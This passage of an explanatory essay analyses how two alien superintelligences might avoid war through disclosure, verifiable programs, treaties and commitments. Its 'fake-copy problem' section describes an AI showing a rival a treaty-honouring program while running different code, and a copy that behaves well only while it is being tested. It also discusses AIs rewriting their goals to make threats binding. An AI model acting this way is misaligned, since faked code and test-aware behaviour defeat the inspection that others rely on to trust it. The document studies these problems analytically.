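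Two devices that each wait for the other to cooperate could wait for ever. Each device could instead cooperate only with devices on an exact list, but two systems designed in different galaxies are very unlikely to have the same list. DiGiovanni and Clifton adapt a more flexible remedy from Caspar Oesterheld, who discusses this kind of problem in episode 49 of the podcast AXRP (2026). In Oesterheld's version, each program simulates the other and copies what it does, except that with some small probability it cooperates without running the simulation. This exception ends the chain of simulations, and the cooperation at the end is copied back along the chain, so both programs cooperate.

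The exception also lets a cheat gain a little. In DiGiovanni and Clifton's version, if the probability of cooperating without looking is 1 per cent, a cheat can gain at most about 2 per cent of the game's largest payoff.

These results depend on demanding conditions. Disclosure must be impossible to fake, and each side must be able to read the other's device and verify that it controls the other's behaviour, which is itself a hard problem. Both must also start with the same probabilities for how strong each might be, which is a strong assumption about strangers. Even then, under the theorem, a peaceful, efficient outcome can be an equilibrium, but so can wasteful ones, and the theorem does not establish which the players will reach.

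DiGiovanni and Clifton describe their framework as an ideal, and say that no present institution or AI system is transparent enough to use it. They point out that a side may give away private information by sharing its source code. They suggest a secure box in which copies of both systems read each other's code and report only what the two commitment devices output. If a copy tries to send out anything that a device has blocked, the box deletes its contents. Machines at the border could build such a box together and watch each other do it, but their home galaxies would be too far away to take part.

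DiGiovanni and Clifton also worry that AI systems whose developers never coordinated may be unable to understand each other's commitments, especially if these are encoded in a neural network. A and B are an extreme case, because they share no designers, languages or standards. However, they would have a very long time to study each other once their machines had met.

### Fighting the war in simulation

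Two sides could also work out who would win a war and act as if it had taken place. A commenter on a post about Pareto improvements, from the series Udell (2022), *Insights from Dath Ilan*, imagined two sides, Alice and Bob, that declare all their capabilities to a trusted third party, who then calculates how a war would go.

Another commenter pointed out that the simulation's result can give away a secret weapon. Suppose Alice thinks her army is far superior, and the third party reports that Bob has an even chance. She can then infer that Bob has a secret weapon, go home and look for a defence against it. The first commenter therefore added a treaty, signed by both sides before the simulation, that fixes the settlement for every possible result. Alice may find out about Bob's weapon, but she has to accept the settlement as though he had used it against her.

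The objector answered with a game tree in which Bob has a secret exploit half the time. He can surrender, propose binding arbitration or attack at once. If he does not attack, Alice can accept his proposal, go to war, or spend 3 units on an audit that finds any exploit and then go to war. The loser of a war hands over 20 units to the winner, and fighting also uses up 2 of the winner's units and 10 of the loser's. If Bob has an exploit and Alice has not done the audit, each side has an even chance of winning. Otherwise, Alice always wins. Arbitration transfers the average amount that an unaudited war would, which is 20 units from Bob to Alice if he has no exploit and nothing if he has one.

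If Bob always proposes arbitration and Alice always accepts, she gets an average of 10 units. But she can get 15 by doing the audit and fighting, so always arbitrating is not an equilibrium. The commenter found 17 equilibria, and all of them include war at least occasionally. In those equilibria, Alice averages between 6 and 8 units and Bob loses between 13 and 18. Both would do better if they always arbitrated, and Bob would lose only 10.

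Changing the size of the payment would not solve the problem. A Bob with an exploit loses an average of 6 units if he attacks without warning, so he will not agree to pay more than that. Alice can count on 15 units once she has time for an audit, so she will not agree to take less. Bob's proposal gives her that time. They need a way for Alice to promise, before she hears the proposal, not to use it to prepare for war.

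The commenter offered the tree as a counterexample and accepted that other payoffs might make arbitration stable. The tree still shows that both sides won't necessarily choose a less destructive substitute for war when one is available. A and B also have no third party that they both already trust, so they would have to build the arbitrator themselves and then give it the secrets that each is afraid to reveal.

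### Whether sufficiently rational agents ever fight

In a 2017 debate on LessWrong, one participant argued that "sufficiently rational agents will never go to war". The participant reasoned that war wastes resources and happens only when two agents disagree about the likely outcome, in which case at least one of them is wrong. Rational agents would agree on the odds and divide the resources in that proportion.

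Another participant, citing Fearon's paper, replied that the claim ignored commitment problems, which superintelligences might or might not be able to solve. The participant added that it also assumed opponents would share information truthfully, even though the possibility of war gives them a reason not to. The first participant suggested that the two AIs could agree beforehand to accept the result of a simulated war, or of a real war confined to 1 per cent of the universe. The reply was that a lack of information severe enough to cause a war might also prevent such an agreement.

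The defender of the claim then described a procedure much like conditional disclosure. When A claims a hidden advantage, B can bind itself to give A a larger share if an inspection confirms it. DiGiovanni and Clifton's theorem, published six years later, shows that such a bargain can be sustained under certain conditions. The theorem does not answer another participant's objection that A's advantage might be a way of cheating on commitments. A could not reveal such an advantage without destroying the trust that the procedure depends on.

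The defender also conceded that bargaining between AIs is very hard and poorly understood, and explained that "sufficiently rational" was meant to include the ability to bind oneself in advance. With that definition, the claim assumes away one of Fearon's two main causes of war and supplies the main tool for dealing with the other. Whether real superintelligences would have this ability is still an open question.

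### A longer list of causes

Clifton, Martin and DiGiovanni (2022) extended Fearon's list to AI systems in *When would AGIs engage in conflict?*, a post for the Center on Long-Term Risk. They call a conflict costly if some other outcome would have been better for every agent involved. They argue informally that agents who maximise expected value can end up in such a conflict in only a few ways, apart from one kind of case they consider implausible.

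Like Fearon's list, this list includes private information and the inability to make credible commitments. It also includes miscoordination, in which agents make incompatible commitments or other choices that conflict. The remaining cause is the agents' preferences. A system that is spiteful or likes risk may prefer conflict to any available deal, in which case the conflict is not costly by its own standards, however much it destroys.

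*When does technical work to reduce AGI conflict make a difference?*, the introduction to the Center on Long-Term Risk's series, separates the causes of conflict that better technology could remove from those it could not. Agents can avoid some conflicts if they are good enough at disclosing information and making binding commitments. They may not become good enough if early competition between several powerful AI systems developing at the same time makes it risky for any of them to adopt the tools of cooperation, or if there are basic computational limits on how far one agent can verify another.

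A and B have had hundreds of millions of years to develop such tools before they meet, so the pressure of early competition should have eased. They would still face computational limits.

Disclosure and commitment cannot by themselves prevent miscoordination or change a system's goals. If A has committed to accept no less than 60 units of the disputed region and B no less than 50, they will fight even if each knows everything about the other.

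## Keeping an agreement when one side grows stronger

A and B may fight even if they know everything about each other's forces and have made no incompatible commitments. The political scientist Robert Powell gave the fullest account of why in *War as a Commitment Problem* (2006), which studies bargains between sides whose relative strength is changing. Both sides may prefer a given border to war today, but the growing side may want to move it later. If the other side foresees this, it may attack while it still has a reasonable chance of winning.

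Powell thought his field relied too heavily on private information. Hidden strength can explain why a war begins, but each side learns what the other can do within a few years of fighting, and many wars last longer than that. Of the 123 civil wars that began between 1945 and 1999, 70 lasted at least five years. He also cites Britain in 1939, which became more willing to fight Hitler as it learned more about what he wanted.

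### A region whose value arrives over time

In the running example, the disputed region is worth 100 units. Suppose that 10 of those units come in the first period and the other 90 later, because mining takes time. A's forces are growing faster than B's, so A's chance of winning a war will rise from 0.6 now to 0.95 later. Each side still loses 15 units in a war, whenever it happens, and the winner takes everything that remains.

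If B attacks now, it can expect 0.4 × 100 − 15 = 25 units. If it waits, it can expect 0.05 × 90 − 15 = −10.5 units from a later war, so by then it would rather give up the region than fight. If A makes the later offers, it will therefore offer B nothing. Waiting then gives B at most the first period's 10 units, so B attacks now.

| | A gets | B gets |
|---|---|---|
| War now | 45 | 25 |
| B waits, and A makes the later offers | at least 90 | at most 10 |
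| A binds itself to leave B 30 for good | 70 | 30 |

Both would gain if A could bind itself to permanently leave B between 25 and 55 units, say 30. A would like to make this promise now, but it will have no reason to keep it later, and B knows that. A cannot compensate B in advance either, because the first period contains only 10 units.

The outcome here depends on who makes the later offers. If B made them, it could offer A its later war payoff of 70.5 units and keep 19.5, which with the first 10 comes to 29.5. That is better than 25, so B would wait. Powell's own test for war is stricter, because it does not depend on who makes the offers. Leaving out discounting, war is certain when

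(A's later war payoff) − (A's war payoff now) > (total value) − (sum of both war payoffs now)

The left side measures how much stronger A becomes, and the right side is what A and B together save by not fighting. In the example, the left side is 25.5 and the right side is 30, so peace is still possible. If A and B each lost only 10 units by fighting, the right side would fall to 20, below the left. B would then get 30 units by attacking and at most 24.5 by waiting, whatever the bargaining procedure.

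A shift in power is therefore more likely to cause a war when the war would destroy little. If nearly all of the region's value is still to come, B will attack whenever A's chance of winning is going to rise by more than the two sides' combined losses, measured as a share of the region. If combined losses are 30 per cent, A's chance can rise by up to 30 percentage points without B attacking. With the figures from Shulman's argument about conquering stars, where each side loses a ten-thousandth of a unit, B would attack if the chance were going to rise by more than two parts in a million.

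In this model the declining side starts the war, because the rising side gains by waiting. Monteiro and Debs (2018), in *An Economic Theory of War*, object that some weak but rising states have gone to war, including Germany and Japan in the Second World War. They add that earlier theories did not make a state's growth depend on the international economy. For A and B, this means that if B can slow A's growth without fighting, perhaps by occupying unclaimed systems that A needs, A may no longer gain by waiting.

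### First strikes, strategic ground and standing guard

Powell found the same mechanism behind wars that look different. Some begin because attacking first brings an advantage. Suppose that striking first raises either side's chance of winning by 15 percentage points. A would then expect 60 units from striking first and B would expect 40. Together these equal everything there is to divide, so a peaceful border has no surplus to offer either side. With any larger advantage, at least one side prefers to attack at every possible border. A side that keeps negotiating gives its opponent the chance to strike first, and in that sense every round of negotiation shifts power.

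An agreement is also hard to keep when the disputed territory is itself a source of strength, like the Golan Heights in 1967. Each concession weakens the side that makes it and invites the next demand. Fearon showed that this need not lead to war. If small concessions change the odds of winning a war only slightly, the stronger side can keep demanding just as much as the other will give up without fighting. War can break out when one small piece of ground changes the odds a great deal. Powell calculated that if war would destroy 30 per cent of what is at stake, a single concession has to shift the odds by about 43 percentage points to make war certain.

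A single galaxy probably matters little to a superintelligence that has 100,000 of them. A planet might matter a lot if the two sides have just arrived in the same planetary system and that planet holds most of the system's loose matter.

In Powell's last case, the burden of guarding a border can lead to war even if the balance of power stays the same. Guarding uses resources every year for as long as the border exists, and a war that removed the neighbour would end the need for it. In 1953, President Eisenhower worried that the cost of deterring the Soviet Union indefinitely might drive the United States either to war or to some form of dictatorship. In the running example, A would get 60 units from a peaceful 60–40 border, or 45 from war. If guarding that border for ever took more than 15 units, and victory or defeat would end the need to guard it, A would do better to fight. Sentinels,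 patrols and dispersed habitats on the scale that Millidge recommends could take a noticeable share of a galaxy's output. A defence-dominant border takes fewer resources to guard, because a small force can hold it.

### When growing swarms shift the balance

In *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, Goldstein expects power shifts to be especially severe between humans and AI, because AI systems improve steadily with more computing power and data, sometimes gain abilities suddenly, and may improve themselves. He adds that a fast shift leaves the declining side little time to find allies or strengthen itself. Two technologically mature superintelligences have already passed the stage of rapid improvement. But if one side is still inventing, a single breakthrough could change the odds in a war far more than any transfer of territory.

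For mature systems, the dangerous time is probably just after contact. Suppose both sides have recently landed in the same planetary system. B's swarm is consuming a planet the size of Mercury and has completed 80 of the 83 doublings the planet allows. A's swarm is on a previously untouched planet eight times as massive and has completed 70 of 86. B now has about a thousand times as many machines as A, but after sixteen more doublings A will have eight times as many as B. B can attack now and lose almost nothing, or wait and live beside a much stronger neighbour. Under Powell's test, B attacks unless A can bind itself first.

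Such shifts become smaller once the swarms have used up the loose matter and the fronts have moved on. In the earlier worked example, A's expansion is 750 million years old at contact and B's is 500 million, so A's territory has about 3.4 times the volume of B's. If we ignore what each loses along the border, that ratio then shifts in B's favour by only about 0.2 per cent every million years. Much of the extra volume is also too far from the border to affect a war there for a very long time.

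Whether a shift in power counts as fast depends on how often the two sides can renegotiate. If machines at the border can adjust the terms every century, even rapid growth leads to small, regular concessions of the kind Fearon described. If they have to consult A's home galaxy, a message and its reply take 1,200 million years, during which the ratio of volumes falls from 3.4 to about 1.5. Both sides therefore have reason to let the machines at the border make new bargains themselves.

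Even after both sides have settled, the balance of power can still shift if only one of them stores energy instead of using it. That side becomes stronger, its neighbour may not be able to see the store, and the two could drift towards war.

### Enforcing a treaty across light-years

Even when neither side is growing, each may be tempted to cheat. No court stands above A and B, so a treaty has to be worth keeping. Suppose that a side gains g units a year by cheating until its neighbour detects it after t years, and that from then on it loses l units a year, because the neighbour stops cooperating or takes something back. Let d be the yearly discount factor, the value today of one unit received a year from now. Adding up the years gives a total gain of g(1 − d^t)/(1 − d) and a total loss of l × d^t/(1 − d). The treaty therefore holds when

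g(1 − d^t) ≤ l × d^t

This is the ordinary arithmetic of repeated games, with the speed of light setting the delay. If the gain and the loss are equal and each side discounts the future by one part in ten million a year, the treaty survives delays of up to about 7 million years. Other values give these limits:

| Yearly loss after detection | Discounting of one in a million a year | One in ten million | One in a billion |
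|---|---|---|---|
| A tenth of the yearly gain | 95,000 years | 950,000 years | 95 million years |
| Equal to the yearly gain | 690,000 years | 6.9 million years | 690 million years |
| Ten times the yearly gain | 2.4 million years | 24 million years | 2.4 billion years |

The delay should include the time the neighbour's response takes to arrive. Between galaxies as far apart as Andromeda and the Milky Way, light from the violation takes 2.5 million years to arrive, and a projectile sent back at 90 per cent of light speed takes almost 2.8 million. The total, 5.3 million years, is within the limit for equal gains and losses at a discount rate of one in ten million a year. A treaty that relied on A's home galaxy to detect and punish violations at the border would require a far lower discount rate, below about one part in 1.7 billion a year.

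A paperclip maximiser that doesn't care when its paperclips exist has no discount rate of this sort, although it may still allow for the chance that something will end the treaty. If it ignores that chance, its choice depends on how long the resources will last. If cheating gains as much per year before detection as it loses per year afterwards, it is worthwhile only if detection takes more than half of the remaining time.

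The formula makes enforcement look easier than it is, because it applies only if the victim can still punish the cheat. A side that spends a few million years building an overwhelming force undetected never suffers the loss l. A treaty should therefore forbid the early steps of a military build-up, when the neighbour could still respond.

B may also be unable to tell whether an image that is millions of years old shows a weapon or a power station. If B punishes on weak evidence, it may start a war over a violation that never happened, and if it waits until it is sure, the delay t grows. A lenient first response would limit the damage from a false alarm, but it would also reduce l and so make cheating more attractive.

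*CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) provides some evidence on how repetition affects cooperation among AI systems. It tested six language models on the Prisoner's Dilemma and three similar games. The models consistently defected when they played only once. Repeating the game helped, but much less when partners varied, and binding contracts and trusted mediators worked best. A and B would at least have the same partner for billions of years, but they would have no outsider to enforce a contract or mediate.

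### Borders that enforce themselves

A border is safest when neither side would gain by attacking across it, whatever the two have promised. Suppose B holds its 30 units as settled, fortified territory. A gains by attacking only if 30 times its chance of taking that territory is more than the 15 units it would lose in the war. In the open fighting of the earlier example, A's chance was 0.95, so it could expect to take 28.5 units. If fortification brings that chance below one half, A does better to leave B alone, however strong A has grown elsewhere.

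Fortified territory also gives A a way to compensate B in advance. A's promise of future income is worth little to B, but once B has a galaxy it can hold by itself, it doesn't have to rely on A's promise. The best time to hand over the galaxy is before A becomes much stronger.

Defence dominance also weakens the motive for preventive war. If taking territory requires ten times the resources of holding it, A can grow from equality to nine times B's strength and still be unable to conquer B. B would face the same disadvantage if it attacked A first. This protection is weakest at contact, when neither side has had time to fortify, so the first useful agreement might be a truce in which both stop where they are and build defences.

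A buffer zone that both sides agree to leave empty would make such a truce easier to keep. Any machine found there is a violation, so nobody has to judge whether it is a weapon. Such a zone already exists between galaxies, and it contains very little that anyone wants. Inside a galaxy like the Milky Way, a strip 1,000 light-years wide through the middle of the disc would take up about 1.3 per cent of the disc's area. The zone also gives warning of an attack. If a sentinel at the far edge of that strip saw a projectile enter at 90 per cent of light speed, its signal would reach the defender 111 years before the projectile did. A buffer zone is less effective against a small self-replicating probe that drifts across cold and slow, because the sentinels may never detect it.

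Letting the other side see and count one's forces shortens the detection time t, which is the most useful change either side can make. If B's inspectors live in A's border systems and report within six years, the treaty with equal gains and losses holds even when each side discounts the future by 10 per cent a year. But visible forces are easier to target, and the case for defence dominance depends on hidden reserves and habitats that move unpredictably. As a compromise, each side could show the factories and launchers near the border, whose growth matters most to its neighbour, and hide where its reserves are. Each side would still be unsure how large the other's reserves were.

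### Commitments that the other side can read

Where geography gives too little protection, A might make its promise credible by showing B the program that controls its forces. The computer scientist Moshe Tennenholtz formalized this idea in 2004 as program equilibrium. Each player submits a program to act for it, and each program can read the other before choosing. The programs are in equilibrium when neither player could do better by submitting a different one.

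Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026), in *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*, use a Prisoner's Dilemma to explain how players can cooperate when each submits a program that can read the other's. Mutual cooperation gives each player 2 and mutual betrayal gives each 0. If only one betrays, the betrayer gets 3 and the other gets −1. Tennenholtz's program cooperates if the other program's text is identical to its own, and otherwise betrays. If both players submit it, each gets 2. A player who wants the 3 has to submit a different program, but Tennenholtz's program then betrays, so that player gets 0 at best. Cooperation is therefore an equilibrium even though the game is played only once.

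For this to work, each side must be able to read the other's whole program, and the program must really control what its owner does. The two programs must also match character for character, so A and B would have to write a common one after meeting.

Mihály Bárász and co-authors removed the need for matching texts in 2014. Their program, FairBot, searches for a mathematical proof that the other program will cooperate with it. It cooperates if it finds one and otherwise betrays. Two FairBots seem to be stuck, since each waits for proof that the other will act. A theorem that the logician Martin Löb proved in 1955 gets them out:

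1. Let P be the statement that both FairBots cooperate.
2. If there were a proof of P, each program would find it and cooperate, so P would be true.
3. The programs can prove step 2 for themselves. They can prove, in other words, that if P is provable then P is true.
4. By Löb's theorem, a system that can prove this about a statement can also prove the statement itself.
5. P is therefore provable, both programs find the proof, and both cooperate.

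FairBot cannot be cheated as long as its logic proves only true statements, because it never cooperates without a proof that the other side will. Later work showed that the argument still holds when each program can search only for proofs up to some length, provided the limit is high enough. Duclaux and colleagues checked this version by computer.

The method needs a reliable system of logic, enough computing power to find the proofs, and programs simple enough to reason about. *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (Lin, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) notes that no procedure can work out how every possible program will behave, a result known as Rice's theorem. A can avoid much of this problem by writing a program that is easy to check, which it has reason to do because it wants B to find the proof. A harder problem is that A's full intelligence may not fit into such a program.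 A could put a simple, provable program in charge of its border weapons, but it would then have to show that its more complicated parts could not override that program.

Experience with real programs is discouraging. *The Open-Strategy Dictator Game* (Glass, 2026) describes a 2013 tournament in which programs received each other's source code, but the top three did not use it and played at random. The theory also cannot yet settle what happens with some very short programs. Duclaux and colleagues describe one that always cooperates with their version of FairBot, but whether FairBot cooperates back depends on an unsolved problem about the length of proofs.

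Readable programs also make cooperation possible, but not certain. Two programs that always betray are still in equilibrium, however well each can read the other. Duclaux and colleagues let the more successful of eight programs spread through a population, which ended up cooperating fully from every random starting mixture they tried. A and B have no population to evolve in and may get only one attempt, so they would have to choose the cooperative equilibrium deliberately.

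Language models can now read and write such programs. In *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025) gave models the code of 239 strategies for a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma and asked whether each would cooperate for ten rounds with a player that always cooperates. The best model was right 88 per cent of the time when the strategies' names were hidden, and 84 per cent when every name in the code was scrambled. They then had copies of another model, Kimi K2, write programs to play against each other in ten runs of ten rounds each. Before each new round, a player could read its opponent's previous program and rewrite its own. Some players were told to cooperate honestly, some to deceive where it helped, and some to score as highly as possible. The deceivers did not do much better than their opponents, and after the first round about 90 per cent of new programs showed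 some reaction to the opponent's last one. When successful types could spread, honest cooperators and deceivers were each stable in the Prisoner's Dilemma, but the score-maximisers took over in a game about collecting coins on a grid. These were 2025 models, so the accuracy figures are a lower bound on what AI systems can do. However, the experiment guaranteed that each player saw its opponent's real code, and A and B cannot assume that they will.

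Glass replaces code with plain-language descriptions of strategies, which the players can read. His motivating example is a first contact in deep space, in which the stronger species can study the weaker one before deciding how to treat it. One player either splits a sum equally or keeps it all, and a language model works out which choice that player's written strategy implies, given the other player's strategy. Across all 81 pairings of nine strategies, a strategy that shares with anyone who would share with it scored highest, at 59.1. Always sharing scored 48.1, and always taking scored 40.4. Two other models agreed with the first judge on 79 and 78 of the 81 decisions. This method still works when a description is reworded, whereas a program that compares texts would fail. However, when each player would share only if the other would, the judge resolved the circularity in favour of sharing,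 and A and B would have no such judge.

### The fake-copy problem

A can show B a program, but it is much harder to show that this program alone controls A's forces. A could write a program that appears to honor the treaty, let B study it for a thousand years, and run a different program on its warships.

Suppose each side could always swap its program for another that looks the same to its opponent but acts differently. Duclaux and colleagues prove that, when neither side randomises, the only stable outcomes are then those of the original game without readable programs. In the Prisoner's Dilemma both players betray, and in the running example B attacks.

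One researcher had argued that AIs could prove their commitments by letting others inspect copies of them, but accepted that there was a serious gap. The researcher knew of no paper on readable programs that explained how one agent could get enough evidence that it had received the other's actual code. Advanced AIs might well find a way, but they might equally find ways to deceive each other that nobody has thought of, because greater intelligence helps with forging code as much as with inspecting it.

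A could let B read the code on the machines A uses to communicate. B would then know what those machines run, but not whether A has other copies elsewhere that will activate on a certain date. This access would also expose any weaknesses in A's code. Digital signatures could show that a program is unchanged, but only if someone other than A holds the signing key, and the two sides have no third party that both trust. B could test a copy of A's program, but a copy that can tell when it is being tested can behave well until the test is over. The most promising response is for the two sides to build something new together instead of copying existing code, with each side watching every step. They might construct a joint successor in the same way.

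B may need to know only what could reach the border, rather than A's whole mind. A fleet more than 1,000 light-years away needs more than 1,000 years to arrive, so if B's inspectors have accounted for every machine within that distance, no hidden fleet can arrive sooner. But the inspectors could miss a single 30-gram replicator buried in an asteroid, which could grow into a fleet inside the inspected region. Nobody knows how to search a thousand light-years of rubble for an object that small.

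B also doesn't need to be certain that A's program is genuine. Suppose the program promises B 30 units, 10 in the first period and 20 later, and B believes it is fake with probability f. B then expects 10 + 20(1 − f) units from peace and 25 from war, so it accepts if f is no more than a quarter. If A promises 40 units, with the extra 10 also coming later, B accepts when f is as high as a half, and A still does better than the 45 units it would get by fighting. A can therefore make up for some of B's doubt by offering a larger share. But A would gain by faking its program if it could, whatever it says about its intentions, so f is B's estimate of the probability that A can make a fake that passes B's inspection.

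Duclaux and colleagues found something similar in simulations where programs had only partial information about their opponents. Each program cooperated if it was confident enough that it faced an opponent it would cooperate with under full information. When the programs required 50 per cent confidence, full cooperation became stable once a signal based on behaviour removed 14 per cent of their uncertainty about which program they faced. When they required 80 per cent, the signal had to remove 48 per cent, and when they required certainty, they needed complete information. However, none of the eight programs could disguise itself, which a superintelligence would try to do if it could gain a galaxy that way.

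If A and B solve the problem, they will be able to prove threats as well as promises. A could show B a verifiable program that leaves B 30 units permanently. A could instead show B one that offers only 26 units, just above the 25 that B expects from war, and commits A to fight if B refuses. A would gain by showing B the second program before B makes a commitment of its own.

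## Threats, and commitments made before contact

Threats and promises are both hard to believe when the side that made them would do better by breaking them. Carrying out a threat after the other side has refused, for example, is a pure loss. *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis* (Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström, 2020) argues that an AI could make both believable by visibly rewriting its goals so that it would do worse by breaking its word.

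In one example, two agents must agree on how to split $100 or get nothing. An agent that has given itself an enormous aversion to receiving less than $80 will probably get $80, but if both agents have done this, both get nothing.

### Binding oneself first

Game theorists call this kind of contest Chicken, after the game in which two drivers speed towards each other, each hoping the other will swerve. A driver who visibly throws the steering wheel out of the window wins, but if both drivers do this at the same time, they crash.

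Suppose that, if neither side made a commitment, A would get 60 units and B would get 40. Before they meet, A can commit to fighting unless it gets 70 units, and B can commit to fighting unless it gets 50.

| | B stays flexible | B binds itself to get 50 |
|---|---|---|
| A stays flexible | A 60, B 40 | A 50, B 50 |
| A binds itself to get 70 | A 70, B 30 | War: A 45, B 25 |

If A has bound itself and B knows it, B does better to take 30 units than to fight for an expected 25. The same holds the other way round. But if both have bound themselves, their demands add up to 120 and they go to war.

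Each side gains on average by binding itself if it thinks the chance that the other has done so is below two-thirds. If each puts that chance at a half, both bind themselves and war is certain, even though both have calculated correctly. If each side lost 40 units by fighting instead of 15, binding would be worthwhile only if the chance were below a quarter.

### The commitment race

Daniel Kokotajlo (2019), in *The Commitment Races problem*, argued that AI systems could rush into commitments like these with disastrous results. The argument concerns agents he calls consequentialists, which choose purely by expected consequences. They ignore history, including whether someone created the present situation in order to exploit them. It runs as follows:

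1. Such an agent threatens others whenever it expects them to give in and not retaliate.
2. It also gives in to credible threats, unless it has enough of a reputation to protect.
3. An agent that commits first can therefore control much of what the other does.
4. Each agent wants to commit as early as possible, before it has learned or thought as much as it otherwise would.
5. Agents that commit in ignorance of each other may make incompatible commitments, and then neither can back down.

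In Kokotajlo's sense, an agent commits first if it has not yet learned of the other's commitment when it makes its own, regardless of which commitment came earlier by the clock. In the earlier worked example, A expands for 694 million years before any of its machines can see B's launch, and B expands for 417 million years before any of its machines can see A's. Both have ample time to bind themselves before learning anything about the other, so both could be first.

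The argument also gives an agent a reason to avoid learning about its rival. If B knows that A will inspect it before deciding, B binds itself to get 50, and A's best response is to accept 50. If A instead binds itself without looking, and B looks, A gets 70, which is 20 units more. Even without inspecting B, A can lose by working out what B has probably done, if B expected A to work it out and yield. A may therefore want to stop thinking about B early on, when it understands least about the game.

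Kokotajlo argues that even a superintelligence, weighing the advantages of learning more against those of committing early, would still be pushed by the latter to commit too soon. It might also have made the commitment in its first days, when it was much less capable, and could still be carrying it out hundreds of millions of years later. He tells of a friend who, as a toddler, threatened to hold her breath until her parents gave her sweets, and asks what would have happened if she had been able to bind herself to the threat.

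Another objection is that people rarely carry out ruinous threats. Kokotajlo answers that an AI can bind itself just by altering its code, and that it may care less about its reputation if it doesn't expect to deal with many other powerful agents. Miller and colleagues add that an AI able to rewrite its goals has less to lose by breaking its word, since it can make itself trustworthy again. Kokotajlo does not claim that disaster is the usual outcome, and he is not certain that the problem is large.

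*CLR's Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda* (DiGiovanni, 2026) describes a scenario in which two AIs can each lock a successor into demanding 60 per cent of some resource, with a delay before either can verify what the other has done. Each could add an escape clause that withdraws the demand if the other turns out to have made an incompatible one. But each may leave the clause out for fear that the other will see it and make a high demand because of it.

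### Deciding as if one had not yet looked

Some people think that a better way of making decisions would end the race. An updateless agent follows the plan that looked best before it learned what situation it was in, even if departing from it would now be better. In the standard example, a fair coin is tossed. If it lands heads, the agent is asked to pay $100. If it lands tails, the agent receives $1,000, but only if a reliable predictor judges that it would have paid on heads. When the coin lands heads, an ordinary agent refuses because it would gain nothing by paying, but an updateless agent pays because a policy of paying was worth $450 on average before the toss.

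An updateless agent facing threats seems to have no reason to hurry to bind itself. Suppose A learns that B has bound itself to demand 50 units. An ordinary A accepts 50 because war would bring it only 45. An updateless A asks what reply it would have chosen in advance, knowing that B might predict it. If B binds itself only when it expects A to yield, a policy of refusing stops B from binding itself, and A gets 60. A doesn't have to bind itself early or avoid looking at B, since nothing it learns will make it yield. Yudkowsky holds that a rational agent should never need to stay ignorant, unless someone else will accept a loss to punish it for what it knows.

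An updateless plan can go wrong because it depends on the beliefs an agent starts with. Suppose A and B are both updateless, and each starts out thinking the other is only 30 per cent likely to bind itself. A's best plan is then to demand 70 whatever it later learns, which it expects to bring 62.5 units on average, against 57 from staying flexible. B's best plan is to demand 50 whatever it later learns. When they meet, each discovers that the other has bound itself, but neither changes its demand, because both planned to ignore such news.

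An agent can avoid this clash by letting its behaviour depend on what it learns about the other side, but that gives the other side a way to manipulate it. Nobody has found a rule for choosing which information to use that works for all starting beliefs. One researcher who studied the trade-off puts the chance that most superintelligences would converge on the same version of updatelessness and reliably avoid commitment races below 50%. Another suggestion is that an AI postpone the dangerous thoughts, which are detailed predictions of what its rivals would commit to, until it has found a good policy. In the meantime it could study bargaining in general for as long as it liked. A and B have hundreds of millions of years to do this before they meet, provided that neither commits itself before it thinks of postponing.

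### Whether capable agents would reward a threat

Yudkowsky replied to Kokotajlo that commitment races trap only agents that respond foolishly to someone who has already committed to a demand. If committing first wins an agent no more than a fair division would, no agent gains by rushing to do it. Kokotajlo agreed that agents worth calling rational would probably handle the problem well. But he said they would not be consequentialists in his sense, and he was not sure that the AI systems people build would be like them. Developers might base an AI on standard decision theory, or it might develop a habit of giving in to threats early in its development and start making commitments before it had learned better.

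A further objection is that even wise agents can end up at war. B may have bound itself long ago because it expected to meet a rival that yields. Since B can no longer change its mind, refusing it deters nobody and leads to war. Kokotajlo accepted that an agent can be impossible to exploit and still suffer badly. Another participant, who had worked on the problem on and off since 2009, doubted that a good solution exists even in theory. Yudkowsky conceded that he didn't know how to resolve a basic structural problem, and said he had only been describing properties that a solution would need.

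Refusing threats also requires recognising them. *Factors of extortion scenarios*, an essay on the site s-risks.org, notes that giving in to extortion encourages others to try it, whereas a successful bargain gives nobody a reason to harm either side. Yet a seller who withholds goods until the customer pays is also making a demand and attaching a penalty for refusal. Miller and colleagues ask how an AI could give itself an aversion to blackmail that still let it buy a coffee for $3.95.

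One workable test is to call an announced penalty a threat if the side announcing it would carry it out only in the hope of making someone yield. Suppose A expects to get 45 units from war. If B offers 40, A does better by fighting, so its warning that it will fight only states its interests. If B offers 60 and A says it will fight unless it gets 70, fighting would leave A worse off than accepting, so A is making a threat. To apply the test, B must know A's war payoff, which A has reasons to hide.

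### When the two sides disagree about what is fair

Two honest sides can disagree about what division is fair, and if they refused every offer they thought unfair, there would be many wars. Yudkowsky proposed refusing such offers only some of the time. In a simple example, A and B are dividing 100 units, and both get nothing if B refuses A's offer. B thinks 50–50 is fair, but A offers B 40 and keeps 60. B accepts with a probability just under 5/6, so A expects just under 60 × 5/6 = 50 units. That is slightly less than A would have got by offering an even split, so A gains nothing by asking for more. B still gets its 40 units most of the time.

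B refuses unfair demands only as often as it must to keep A from gaining by making them. The refusals aren't meant as punishment, and B may think that A has made an honest mistake. B's answer depends only on what A demands, so it doesn't matter whether A committed itself before B had thought about the question.

Refusal in the running example means war, which leaves both sides with something. If B considers 60–40 fair, the highest probability with which it can accept a larger demand from A is

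P(accept) = (A's fair share − A's war payoff) / (A's demand − A's war payoff)

With a fair share of 60 and a war payoff of 45, this gives:

| A's demand | Highest chance that B accepts | Chance of war | B's average result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 62 | 88% | 12% | 36.5 |
| 65 | 75% | 25% | 32.5 |
| 70 | 60% | 40% | 28 |
| 74 | 52% | 48% | 25.5 |

A breaks even at exactly these probabilities. B therefore accepts slightly less often, and lowers the probability by more for larger demands, so that A does worse the more it demands.

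The policy works best if A knows about it and never makes the demand. But if A sincerely believes that it deserves 65 units, there is a 25 per cent chance of war, even though neither side is trying to exploit the other. If A demands 70, B would get 30 units by accepting but averages only 28 under the policy, so it gives up 2 units to discourage such demands. If more destructive weapons raised each side's loss from fighting to 40 units, B could accept a demand for 70 up to 80 per cent of the time without A gaining from the demand.

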